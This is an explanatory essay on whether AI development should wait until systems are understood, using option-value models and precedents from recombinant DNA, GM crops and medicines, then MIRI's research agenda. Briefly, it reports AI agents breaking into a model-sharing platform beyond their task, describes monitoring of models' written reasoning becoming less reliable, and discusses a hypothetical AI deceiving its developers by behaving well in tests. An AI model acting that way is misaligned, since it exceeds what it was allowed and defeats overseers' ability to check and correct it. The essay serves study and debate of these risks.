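# Waiting for understanding before acting: the argument in AI alignment debates

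## What the argument says and what it assumes

The waiting argument is the claim that people should not take an action until they understand what they are acting on, or the effects of acting. It is an old way of reasoning about new technology, and people have applied it to medicines, genetically modified crops and artificial intelligence (AI). In AI, it appears as advice not to build a system, train a larger one, release it or permit its release until somebody understands it. Versions differ in what they forbid and in their lifting condition, which is the stated finding or event that would permit the action.

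A plain example of the argument comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risk of human extinction from AI. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* argues that if superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses the most capable humans, has a decent chance of causing human extinction, developers should wait to build it until they can work out how to do so without that result. The essay's author writes in a personal capacity.

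OpenAI had drawn nearly the opposite lesson from the same uncertainty. Its policy was to treat safety as a science that advances by releasing systems in stages and learning from each release. But OpenAI also accepts a version of the waiting argument. Rediff (2025), an Indian news site, quotes a company post saying that no one should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to "robustly align and control them". The MIRI essay sets its condition earlier, on building such systems rather than deploying them.

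Set out in full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Acting could do serious and irreversible harm.
2. Waiting will yield knowledge that could change the choice.
3. Waiting costs less than that knowledge is worth.
4. Therefore, wait.

If the results of acting were reversible, people could act, watch what happened and correct their mistakes. New knowledge would help with the decision only if it could change the choice. The MIRI essay is mostly about the danger. It also defends the premise about learning by arguing that theories based on past observations can give people reason to avoid an experiment that nobody has run. It does not estimate the downsides of waiting.

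### Terms from AI research

Developers train a model by adjusting a very large set of numbers until its output improves on some measure. In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict text. *Pretraining loss* measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. *Alignment* means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. *Interpretability* is research that explains a model's behaviour from its internal computations. *Recursive self-improvement* means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems.

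Other terms concern restraints on AI development. A *capability threshold* is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will require stronger safeguards. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk in a given use is acceptably low. A *pause* is a halt to training or release, for a fixed time or until a set condition is met. *Pacing* means slowing the growth of capabilities, without halting it, so that safety work can keep up.

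### Three senses of understanding

Understanding a system can mean explaining its mechanism, predicting its behaviour, or bounding the worst outcome it could cause. For example, a strong chess program might use a neural network and run on an isolated laptop. Its programmers can't fully explain from the numbers inside the network why it prefers one move to another. They also can't reliably predict its moves, since anyone who could would play as well as the program does. But they can bound the worst outcome, which is a lost game. The program could therefore run today under a lifting condition that required only a bound, but would have to wait years if the condition required an explanation.

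The chess program's bound comes from its surroundings, but a bound can also come from theory, as it did before the first atomic test in 1945. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), the text of a talk sceptical of AI alarm, recounts how physicists at Los Alamos asked whether the explosion could start a self-sustaining reaction in the nitrogen of the atmosphere. Their analysis showed a satisfactory margin of safety, and they went ahead. They could trust the result because the laws of nuclear reactions were fairly simple and physicists knew them fairly well.

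Nobody has a theory of that kind for frontier models. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), describes AI as "grown more than designed" and reports shortfalls in all three senses. Researchers can find small mechanisms inside a model, much as neuroscientists do in a brain, but they can't fully describe how the whole model works. Large training runs are experiments, and their results sometimes surprise the people who run them. The shortfall in bounds showed when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. They kept to a rule against manipulating people but took other actions well outside their task. OpenAI's main check is to read the reasoning a model writes out as it works, and Pachocki says the company can rely on it less and less. He concludes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly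 at top speed for much longer.

A Chinese critic of Pachocki answers that people may still be able to control what they cannot explain. Huxiu's *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (2026) (roughly, "Silicon Valley's talk of AI brakes must not scare us") points out that humans choose the training data, the measure that training improves and when to stop training. The distinction between explaining and controlling is sound, and the chess program illustrates it. But control over how a model is trained does not limit what the model does once it has tools and a network connection, and Pachocki's evidence from the break-in concerns that later behavior.

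### The value of waiting in numbers

Economists studying decisions about land worked out the logic of waiting in the 1970s. The option value of waiting is what a decision maker gains by delaying an irreversible choice while learning more. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a handbook on cost-benefit analysis, credits the idea to Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and Claude Henry's *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, both published in 1974.

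The OECD chapter illustrates it with a forest that its owner can clear for farming or leave standing. Clearing is permanent, and the owner won't learn the forest's ecological worth until the next period. An owner who waits can then choose the better option. If the worth is high, continuing to preserve the forest yields 320 and clearing it yields 140. If the worth is low, preserving yields 60 and clearing still yields 140. At the start, waiting has an expected value of 232, which is higher than that of either clearing at once or committing to preserve the forest for good.

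A simpler example shows how much a decision maker must learn from waiting to make it worthwhile. Suppose an action yields 100 with probability 0.9 and an irreversible loss of 500 with probability 0.1. Waiting one period reduces the payoff by 10 and reveals, with probability *q*, which outcome the action would have. If waiting reveals nothing, the decision maker acts anyway.

- Acting now is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40.
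- If the wait reveals the truth, the decision maker acts only when the action is safe, which is worth 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90 before the cost of waiting.
- If the wait reveals nothing, acting is still worth 40, before the same cost.
- Waiting is therefore worth 90*q* + 40(1 − *q*) − 10 = 30 + 50*q*.

Waiting is better than acting now when 30 + 50*q* exceeds 40, so *q*, the chance of learning the truth, must be greater than 0.2. If *q* is zero, waiting is worth 30, which is 10 less than acting now.

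The 50 in the formula is the expected loss that knowledge would prevent. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general form, which is the expected value of the best choice made after learning minus the value of the best choice made before it. Here that is 90 − 40. The difference can never be negative, because a person who has learned something can still do what they would have done without learning it. Fisher adds that being able to postpone is valuable only because the decision maker learns by waiting. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, turns the comparison into a rule that investors should commit only when deferring costs more than the expected value of the information to come. In the example, that means comparing 10 with 50*q*.

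A large enough potential loss can rule out acting now, but it doesn't make the study any more likely to succeed, so waiting may still be worse than dropping the project. If the loss rises from 500 to 2,000, acting now is worth 90 − 200 = −110. A decision maker who learns nothing from the study will no longer act, so waiting is worth 90*q* − 10. Dropping the project is worth zero, so waiting is better only if *q* exceeds one ninth.

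It has also changed the burden of proof, the rule that decides which side loses when the evidence doesn't settle the question. The MIRI essay puts the burden on the developer by requiring a company that says its product might cause human extinction to show that it will not.

Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, state the 1974 results for all-or-nothing choices and for benefits that rise linearly, and say that delay can be best even when waiting has a cost. The same is true in the example if the cost is small enough. For choices of degree, such as how much to invest, earlier theorists had found many apparent exceptions. Narain and colleagues argue that the real exceptions are special cases and probably of little practical importance. A halt to AI development is an all-or-nothing choice and pacing is a choice of degree, so the clearest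 results apply better to a halt.

### Whether waiting teaches, and what it costs

Everything in the example depends on *q*, and people disagree about how large it is for AI. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, an earlier statement of the company's strategy, held that what seems right in theory often works out strangely in practice, so developers must learn by deploying weaker systems before stronger ones. Research on firms that buy AI gives the idea some support. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) compares full deployment, a small trial and waiting. A firm that waits can watch the technology improve, but it learns nothing about how AI would work in its own organisation. A trial provides that knowledge at limited cost.

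The comparison carries over to frontier models only if the trial itself is safe. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* cites earlier work holding that a sequence of decisions counts as a real option only where the downside is bounded and the decision maker has a credible right to act later. The MIRI essay denies that the downside is bounded for the most ambitious trial proposed, building an AI able to solve alignment. It argues that nobody knows how far the ability to solve alignment is from the ability to cause a global catastrophe.

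But researchers might not learn much from stopping everything either. Pachocki thinks a satisfactory theory of how models generalise, or apply what they learned in training to new situations, is unlikely to arrive soon without help from more powerful AI. If he is right, *q* is low for a halt imposed today and might be higher for one imposed later. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models when to schedule an extra period of safety research. Doing the research first is best when it is equally productive at every stage and its findings stay valid for later models. Postponing it is better only if stronger models make the research more productive and early findings would not have stayed valid. Even then, developers face the hazards of the intervening period without the protection that earlier research would have given.

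The expected loss from waiting is no easier to estimate, because waiting can itself be dangerous. Suppose the delay in the example also carries a 1 in 100 chance of losing 500 to a threat that acting would have averted. The expected loss from waiting rises from 10 to 15, and *q* must now exceed 0.3. Pachocki points to this kind of threat when he says the strongest reason to keep training smarter models quickly is the need for defences against other AI systems.

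Competition can eliminate the value of waiting. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most kinds of work. A competitor who waits either loses power to a rival whose system works or suffers the catastrophe when the rival's system fails. Because the catastrophe harms everyone no matter who causes it, making it more severe does not slow the race. In the example, the expected loss of 50 is the same whether a competitor waits or acts, so it does not affect the choice. Waiting also hurts some competitors more than others. Huxiu objects that a country that is behind would never catch up if it slowed down, and that audits and mandatory standards would lock in the current ranking by law.

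The argument's implications also depend on which option counts as the action. In climate policy, people have proposed postponing emissions cuts. The OECD chapter notes that both cutting and waiting have irreversible effects, since society cannot recover the money it spends on controls or undo the warming that occurs while it waits. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) finds that waiting can be best when knowledge comes fast and the climate changes slowly, and that early action is better when learning is slow and tipping points are close. The MIRI essay quotes a 1997 Mobil advertisement that used a waiting argument to support carrying on as before, promising better answers on global warming within a decade.

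In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Geoffrey Irving (2026), a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, puts the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at about 50%. He expects the basic disputes about AI to stay open until it is too late to change course. He therefore rejects waiting for answers before restraining AI, much as the precautionary principle does, but supports the other kind of waiting by calling for a pause in development now.

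### Two ways to fail and five questions

The argument is meant to prevent acting too early, which causes harm that obtainable knowledge would have prevented. Its characteristic failure is indefinite delay, which happens when the lifting condition is missing, cannot be checked or cannot be met. In the example, acting too early means a loss of 500 one time in ten. Indefinite delay means forgoing an action that is safe nine times in ten, and losing another 10 each time the decision maker renews the wait. A stricter lifting condition makes acting too early less likely but indefinite delay more likely.

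Five questions bring out what a particular use of the argument assumes:

1. *What must people understand?* The answer should specify a mechanism, a prediction or a bound, because evidence for one may be no evidence for the others.
2. *Who judges whether they understand it?* A developer, a regulator and a rival may read the same evidence differently, and each has something to gain from the verdict.
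3. *Does waiting produce the knowledge?* This is the size of *q*, and it depends on what researchers do during the wait and on whether they need the forbidden system in order to learn.
4. *What does waiting cost, and whom?* The people who bear the cost of delay may not be those whom the delay protects.
5. *What happens if nobody ever meets the condition?* The action may go ahead by default, the ban may become permanent, or somebody may have the authority to revise the condition.

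## Three earlier cases: recombinant DNA, genetically modified crops and medicines

In July 1974 a group of American biologists asked colleagues around the world to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA until the dangers were clearer. Seven months later most of the work could resume. Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. At the time, they usually copied it by putting it into the bacterium *E. coli* and letting the bacteria multiply.

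### The 1974 halt

The concern grew out of an experiment that Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, was planning in 1971. He wanted to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, recounts that the microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned Berg to object that *E. coli* lives in the human gut. Berg had not planned to put the virus into bacteria, but he held off because he could not be certain that he and his staff were safe, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Other laboratories moved faster, and in 1973 Herbert Boyer told a conference that researchers had joined two plasmids, small rings of bacterial DNA, that carried resistance to different antibiotics. The conference's chairs asked the US National Academy of Sciences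 to examine the hazards, and the Academy turned to Berg.

In the letter *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, eleven scientists (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974) asked researchers to defer two types of experiment. One type would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The scientists feared that altered *E. coli* might spread among people and animals and pass the new genes to other bacteria. They admitted that they had few data and that the risk was potential rather than demonstrated. They also accepted that some worthwhile experiments would have to be postponed or abandoned.

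The signatories' terms allowed researchers to resume once they had either better evaluated the hazards or had adequate methods to stop the molecules from spreading. In the terms used earlier, either a prediction or a bound would be enough. The signatories also asked for an international meeting early the next year, which gave the halt an approximate review date.

Scientists everywhere complied with the moratorium, although some resented it. Cassata and de Chadarevian (2025), in *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, quote the Zürich biologist Charles Weissmann as saying that some people in Europe suspected the Americans had obtained the first interesting results and were now using a moratorium to keep others out.

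### Asilomar and graded permission

About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference center in California in February 1975. They had learned little about the hazards since July. When James Watson, who had signed the letter, called for an end to the halt, the biochemist Maxine Singer asked what had changed in six months. Berg and Singer (1995) later acknowledged in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that the conference had few data on which to base a scientifically defensible judgment. Fredrickson explains that scientists had stopped the very experiments that would eventually have to supply the answers. The halt therefore had a low *q*, the chance that waiting reveals the truth, for the question of hazard.

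The participants made their progress on containment. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, led a session on making bacteria and viruses that could not survive outside the laboratory. By the next morning, a group of virus specialists had a design on paper for a safer virus to carry the DNA. On the last morning of the conference, Brenner suggested testing opinion on a single sentence: "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." The participants backed it overwhelmingly. Only four or five, including Watson, opposed the full statement.

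Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, set out the principle that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. They proposed four levels:

| Level of risk | Experiments | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards that researchers can assess accurately and expect to be minimal | Ordinary rules of a clinical laboratory, such as no eating and prompt disinfection |
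| Low | New organisms unlikely to cause more disease, resist treatment or behave differently in nature | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that produces aerosols |
| Moderate | A real chance of creating an agent that causes disease or ecological disruption | Gloves, negative air pressure, hosts that multiply poorly outside the laboratory |
| High | Potentially severe disease or ecological disruption | Air locks, showers on exit, treated waste, rigorously tested hosts |

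Some experiments stayed off limits, including copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, copying toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of any culture able to make harmful products. Berg and colleagues wanted protection to be strictest at the start and to change as knowledge improved. They admitted that the first estimates of risk would be partly intuitive.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the research in the United States, adopted the provisional statement as interim rules the day after the meeting ended. Its director, Donald Fredrickson, issued full guidelines in June 1976. They combined four levels of physical containment with three of biological containment. The biological levels were all based on K-12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli* that is unlikely to colonise the human gut. At the middle level, researchers had to use a weakened strain of which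 only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. At the top level, they also had to confirm its safety by feeding it to animals.

Scientists thus went back to work unable to reliably predict what each new molecule would do, but with a limit on the possible harm that did not depend on knowing this. Part of the limit came from the surroundings, as it does for a chess program on an isolated laptop, and part came from weakening the organism itself. It relied on laboratories following the rules and on the weakened bacteria being as weak as their makers thought, which is why Berg and colleagues insisted on testing them.

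### How the rules loosened

*The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a history for the US Congress, describes how the guidelines were loosened. By 1978 NIH had concluded that they were stricter than necessary, and that December it issued a revised version with a procedure for further changes. In January 1980 it lowered the requirements for some work with K-12, the strain used in about 80% of all studies, and in July 1981 it exempted K-12 research altogether. In 1982 the committee that advised NIH voted 17 to 3 to keep the guidelines mandatory for institutions with NIH funding rather than make them voluntary. The National Academies later reported that nearly 90% of recombinant DNA experiments were exempt.

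This change was partly due to new evidence. The European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO), an association of leading researchers, had designed an experiment to test the fear. Its scientists put DNA from polyoma, a virus that infects mice, into recombinant molecules and measured how well those molecules infected mouse cells. None was as infectious as the viral DNA alone, and most were much less infectious. Specialists also reviewed what they knew about K-12 and concluded in 1977 that it was very unlikely to turn into a dangerous gut pathogen.

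Competition mattered too. Cassata and de Chadarevian show that EMBO conceived its risk experiments partly as a way to reduce regulation. Its committee was urging NIH to relax the rules in 1977, three years before it could cite the final results of the polyoma test. At an NIH hearing that December, EMBO's representative argued for lower containment, and *The New York Times* reported that Europeans were already doing studies that the American rules still blocked. The revised guidelines also suggested shifting the burden of proof to anyone who wanted special precautions. The rules therefore changed before the evidence was complete, although later experience supported the change. Berg and Singer wrote in 1995 that scientists had done millions of experiments without any documented hazard to public health.

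The institutions also made it easier to end the halt. Only a small group of scientists could do the experiments, and they were used to taking guidance from committees of their peers. NIH could withdraw money from anyone who broke the rules. Nobody behind the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI training had that power over AI companies. Because a meeting was already planned, the scientists had to reach a decision while the letter that had called for the halt was still fresh in their memories. They could also sort experiments by level of risk, so they did not have to agree on whether recombinant DNA as a whole was safe. People who disagreed about that could still agree that moving toxin genes was riskier than swapping DNA between bacteria that already exchange it in nature.

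Even so, the wait delayed scientists, and those whose work fell into the stricter classes had to find scarce high-containment laboratories. The European Molecular Biology Laboratory in Heidelberg built a high-risk facility that soon became obsolete as the rules became less strict.

### Who judged

During the conference, a group called Science for the People circulated an open letter arguing that molecular biologists could not wisely regulate the work alone. The group wanted the halt to continue until the public had more say. Senator Edward Kennedy later complained that the scientists "were making public policy" and doing so in private. *CRISPR Democracy*, an essay on gene editing in Issues in Science and Technology, charges that the people who stood to gain most from permissive rules wrote them. The organisers had also kept ethics and biosecurity off the agenda. The scientists had defined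 the danger as an accidental escape from a laboratory, which left out what might happen when companies planted modified crops in open fields.

Berg and Singer reply that the narrow agenda was deliberate, because the conference was short and they thought it premature to discuss uses that were still speculative. The public got a larger role later. In 1977 Congress considered several bills, including one type that would have stopped all the research pending a risk assessment, but passed none. At the end of 1978, NIH added fourteen members, six of whom were not biologists, to its advisory committee.

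The good safety record addresses only part of this criticism. It suggests that the scientists judged the laboratory risk well, or at least erred on the side of caution, but it doesn't show that they were entitled to decide which risks counted. The Asilomar statement warned of serious problems from large-scale use in agriculture, and called for more research on how modified organisms survive in nature before anyone attempted it. The conference agreed on no rules for agricultural use, and in Europe that use led to a much longer wait.

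### The European halt on modified crops

The European Union stopped approving new genetically modified crops in the late 1990s without passing a law or announcing a decision, so sources disagree about the dates. Agence Europe's *Previous European moratorium on GMOs deemed to have been against multilateral trade* (2006) puts the halt between 1998 and 2004. ASIL's *The WTO Panel on the EC-Biotech Dispute Releases Its Final Report* says the countries that challenged the halt alleged that it began in October 1998. The World Trade Organization (WTO, 2006) reported that its panel had found a general halt from June 1999 to August 2003, when the panel was set up. The European side had denied before the panel that any halt existed.

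The EU never declared its halt on approving genetically modified products, so there was no agreed condition for lifting it. The closest to one was set in June 1999, when Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg said they would block approvals until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing these products. Other governments did not adopt that condition, and a new EU law on releasing modified organisms in 2001 did not restart approvals. The EU began applying its labelling and tracing rules in April 2004 and approved a modified sweet maize the following month, although no new finding about the safety of the crops had settled the matter.

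The United States, Canada and Argentina brought the case to the WTO in 2003. The US trade office, USTR, said more than 25 products were stuck in the EU's review process, some since 1998. According to UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, the EU argued in its defence that governments have a right to require a careful assessment of risk before a modified product goes on sale.

The 2006 ruling left that right intact. According to IISD, a sustainable development institute, its main findings were that the halt had caused undue delay in approval procedures, including those for 24 specific products, and that countries that had banned products already approved in the EU had not given enough scientific evidence for their bans. Oakland Institute's *Summary of the conclusions and recommendations*, written by critics of modified crops about the interim version of the ruling, stresses that the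 ruling was narrow. A government could still pass strict safety laws or reject an application, and the EU's fault was failing to apply its own rules properly.

The ruling therefore distinguished between refusing an application and failing to answer it. A company that receives a refusal can see the reason and challenge it or do another study. If regulators leave an application open, more evidence may make no difference. That happened in the EU, where scientific committees had already assessed many of the products and predicted the effects of particular crops, but several governments wanted labels and traceability, which more biological understanding could not provide.

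### Golden Rice and the price of delay

Golden Rice is a genetically modified rice that makes beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Its developers hoped to reduce vitamin A deficiency, which blinds and kills young children in poor countries. Ingo Potrykus, Peter Beyer and colleagues published the prototype in 2000. The Philippines approved the rice for food in 2019 and in 2021 became the first country to approve it for commercial growing.

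In 2014, the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman published an estimate of the cost of delay. They combined the expected health benefits of the rice in India with a model of option value similar to the one in the forest example in the previous section. They calculated that if the Indian government had been weighing costs and benefits sensibly, it must have perceived risks of at least $199 million a year for about a decade to justify waiting. They also estimated that India lost about 1.4 million life years over the same period because people did not have the rice.

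The estimate assumes Golden Rice was available from the early 2000s, which critics dispute. In 2016 the anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover argued that the main obstacle in the Philippines was the rice itself. The prototype contained little beta-carotene, and a much richer version arrived only in 2005. In field trials, a later line yielded less than the varieties farmers already grew, so breeders had to switch to another line. Adrian Dubock, who helped run the Golden Rice project, put more blame on regulation, which made breeding and field trials slower and more expensive.

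Both accounts can be partly right. If farmers could not have had a usable variety until 2015, most of the 1.4 million life years could not have been saved, but there would still be some loss for each later year in which a ready variety went unused. Estimating such a loss requires a credible date on which the product would have been ready without the delay, and that date is disputed for Golden Rice.

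In April 2024 the Philippine Court of Appeals revoked the permit for commercial growing after farmers' groups and environmental organisations brought a case. The court cited scientific uncertainty and ordered the government to stop until agencies submitted proof of safety and showed that they had complied with the law. Food regulators in Australia and New Zealand, Canada and the United States had already found the rice safe to eat. The judges wanted more certainty than those regulators had required, and they did not say which experiment would provide it. An agency can document legal compliance, but "proof of safety" has no obvious end point, because an opponent can always name a harm that nobody has tested for.

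### Medicines without a mechanism

Drug regulators in the United States require a company to show that a drug is safe enough for its intended use and to provide substantial evidence that it works, usually from controlled trials. The company does not have to explain how the drug works.

Doctors have prescribed lithium for decades without knowing exactly how it works. The Australian psychiatrist John Cade reported in 1949 that it calmed patients with mania. That same year, Americans died after using uncontrolled amounts of lithium as a substitute for table salt. Researchers later tested it in controlled trials, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it for mania in 1970. The trials give doctors reason to expect that lithium will help, although its official US prescribing information still lists the mechanism as unknown. Doctors also know roughly what blood level helps and what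 level is toxic. Because the two are close, they test patients' blood regularly to help limit the risk.

If regulators had required an explanation of how each medicine works before approving it, patients would still be waiting for those whose mechanisms are unknown. But researchers can detect only the harms that a trial's design allows them to see, as the thalidomide disaster made clear.

The German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957. It advertised the drug as exceptionally safe because even very large doses did not kill laboratory rodents. Doctors gave it to pregnant women for nausea, although the company had not tested whether it harmed a fetus. Thousands of women had taken it by the time doctors in Germany and Australia linked it to birth defects in 1961. More than 10,000 children were born with severe malformations, most visibly of the limbs. A test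 on pregnant mice or rats might not have prevented this, because those species are largely resistant to the effect.

The United States escaped most of the harm from thalidomide because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, would not accept the evidence of its safety. An American company applied to sell the drug in September 1960. Under the law at the time, it could start selling after 60 days unless the agency objected. Kelsey repeatedly objected and asked for better data. After British doctors reported nerve damage in patients, she also asked whether the drug was safe in pregnancy. The decisive evidence emerged while she waited, but it came from families in countries where the drug was already on sale. In 1962 Congress shifted the burden of proof, requiring companies to show that a new drug worked and to get the agency's approval before selling it.

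Researchers took about half a century to find thalidomide's mechanism. In 2010 Takumi Ito, Hiroshi Handa and colleagues identified the drug's main target as cereblon, a protein that helps cells mark other proteins for destruction. In 2018 two groups found that thalidomide makes cereblon mark SALL4, a protein embryos need to form limbs, for destruction. Small differences between species help explain why mice are resistant.

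In 1998, without waiting for any of this, the FDA approved thalidomide for a painful complication of leprosy, on the condition that women who could become pregnant used contraception and took regular pregnancy tests. By then doctors could predict the harm and limit exposure to it, and that was enough for a restricted use. Knowing the mechanism now also lets chemists look for the same harm in related compounds before giving them to patients, by checking whether they destroy SALL4. A compound that passes could still harm a fetus in some other way.

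## Theory before building: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and its critics

Researchers at MIRI have long argued that people could not discover the harms of a misaligned superintelligence through use, as they discovered thalidomide's harm to fetuses, because a bad enough failure would leave nobody to correct it. During the 2010s, they tried to work out parts of a theory of alignment before such systems existed.

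### The 2014 agenda

Soares and Fallenstein (2014) set out the programme in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. They wanted developers to have a formal understanding of why a system would behave well, because even extensive testing could not show how it would act outside the tests. They cited an experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a search algorithm modelled on evolution to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. The algorithm turned tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. It could not have found this design in a simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant.

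A formal understanding meant knowing exactly what problem a system should solve, and why that system would solve it. Soares and Fallenstein accepted that nobody could explain why a superhuman system works until somebody had a design for one. But they thought researchers could start defining the problem right away.

Soares and Fallenstein took computer chess as their model. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because a position does not determine the next move. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the whole tree of possible moves. No computer can search the full tree, but programmers can judge a shortcut by how well it approximates the ideal player. Soares and Fallenstein wanted the same kind of foundation for general intelligence. They conceded that engineers have often built things before theorists could explain them, but held that certain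 insights must come first where mistakes can kill people.

Some of the gaps they found were basic. For example, a program might play a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. In this game, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. The copy will make the same choice as the program, yet under standard causal reasoning the program treats the copy's choice as fixed and betrays it. Nobody could satisfactorily explain what would happen if a program did something other than what its code makes it do.

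Another gap was how a program could trust a smarter successor that it designed. The program can't work out in advance everything the successor will do, or the successor would not be smarter, so it needs general reasons to trust the successor's reasoning. But Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that no consistent and sufficiently powerful formal system can prove its own consistency, so a program that relies on formal proof can't simply prove that a successor using the same reasoning is reliable.

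Soares and Fallenstein chose problems that they thought people could not safely hand over to AI. They considered it risky to delegate a crucial task before understanding exactly what was being delegated. Their view conflicts with Pachocki's later hope that more powerful AI will help produce the missing theory, although they allowed that early systems could do some of the work if people had good reason to trust the results.

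### Rockets and deconfusion

*The Rocket Alignment Problem* (2018), a dialogue by MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky on the institute's website, is set in a world where engineers have aircraft but not calculus or Newton's laws. Alfonso, a sceptic, proposes pointing a craft at the Moon and letting the pilot adjust as necessary. Beth, who works for a fictional stand-in for MIRI, replies that nobody knows what path leads to the Moon, and that it may not involve pointing the craft's nose at the Moon.

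Beth's institute is studying how fast a cannon would have to fire an ideal ball for it to circle an airless Earth forever. She knows nobody will reach the Moon by cannon. But anyone who could plot a course there would find the cannonball problem easy, so she takes her colleagues' failure to solve it as a warning. She hopes to raise the chance of success from roughly zero, though she doesn't expect theorems to guarantee a landing.

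Nate Soares, then the institute's director, called this kind of work *deconfusion* in MIRI's *2018 Update*. He meant making a question clear enough that people can think about it without "accidentally spouting nonsense". In his example, even the best mathematicians of 1700 could not coherently say what happens if you subtract infinity from both sides of an equation, whereas a student today can learn the answer from a textbook. He thought AI researchers were similarly confused about what it means to aim a system at a goal, or for a system to reason about the real world rather than about a Go board. The research was meant to help future developers understand such problems clearly, and would contribute to a design only indirectly.

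Alfonso could still reasonably reply that his engineers could launch a rocket, watch it miss and learn something about gravity. MIRI's case therefore also depends on the premise that AI developers could not recover from a comparable failure.

### The first critical try

Yudkowsky defends that premise in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Above some level of capability, an AI system with the wrong goals would kill everyone.
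2. Nobody could learn from that failure and try again.
3. Developers can safely experiment on weaker systems, but some problems appear only in stronger ones.
4. Therefore the first system above that level must work, and experiments on weaker systems cannot by themselves show that it will.

Retries can make success much more likely. Suppose a powerful system poses ten independent problems, and developers have a 90% chance of solving each on the first attempt. Their chance of solving all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If they can see each failure and try once more with the same odds, their chance of solving each problem rises to 99%, and their chance of solving all ten rises to about 90%.

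Yudkowsky accepts that developers can learn a great deal from weaker systems. He says he would settle for a useful system with less than an even chance of killing over a billion people, and he isn't asking for proof of safety. He thinks researchers could probably solve alignment with a century and unlimited retries.

The dispute is mostly about the third step. Yudkowsky's main example is a system that behaves well in order to deceive its developers, which it can do only once it is capable enough. He guesses that this problem would appear about midway through the alignment problems of superintelligence, so around half of them would first appear after deception had begun to make tests unreliable. Developers could try to provoke later problems early, in a laboratory, but they would have to foresee the problems correctly and find solutions that still worked in more capable systems.

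People have succeeded at difficult things on the first attempt, as Apollo 11 did in landing people on the Moon. Its planners had Newton's laws and a rehearsal two months earlier, when Apollo 10's crew flew a lander to within about 16 kilometres of the surface and came back. If the third step is right, AI developers can't hold an equivalent rehearsal, because a system close enough to the real thing to be informative would already be dangerous. Even then, the argument establishes only that experiments leave a gap, not that theorists can fill it.

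### What the programme delivered

The programme's best-known result concerns reasoning about mathematics. Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, which no real reasoner does. Someone may know exactly which program a computer is running and still be unsure what it will print, because working that out takes too long. The agenda had listed this as an open problem called *logical uncertainty*.

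Scott Garrabrant and four MIRI colleagues published an answer in *Logical Induction* (2016). Their algorithm assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic, and refines the probabilities over time. A shorter account by Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, explains the standard it meets in terms of a stock market:

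- Each statement is a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false.
- The reasoner's probability for a statement on a given day is the price at which it will buy or sell that share.
- A trader is any strategy that a computer can run in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input.
- The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no trader who risks only a limited loss can make unlimited profits from it.

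This forces the prices to become sensible. Suppose a list of true statements follows a simple pattern, but each proof takes years. If the reasoner kept pricing the statements at 50 cents, a trader who spotted the pattern could buy every share and collect a dollar on each when its proof arrived. To avoid unlimited losses, the reasoner must learn to price these statements near $1, often long before it sees the proofs. If no efficient trader can find a pattern in the distant decimal digits of pi, as might be the case, the price of "this digit is 7" must settle near 10 cents.

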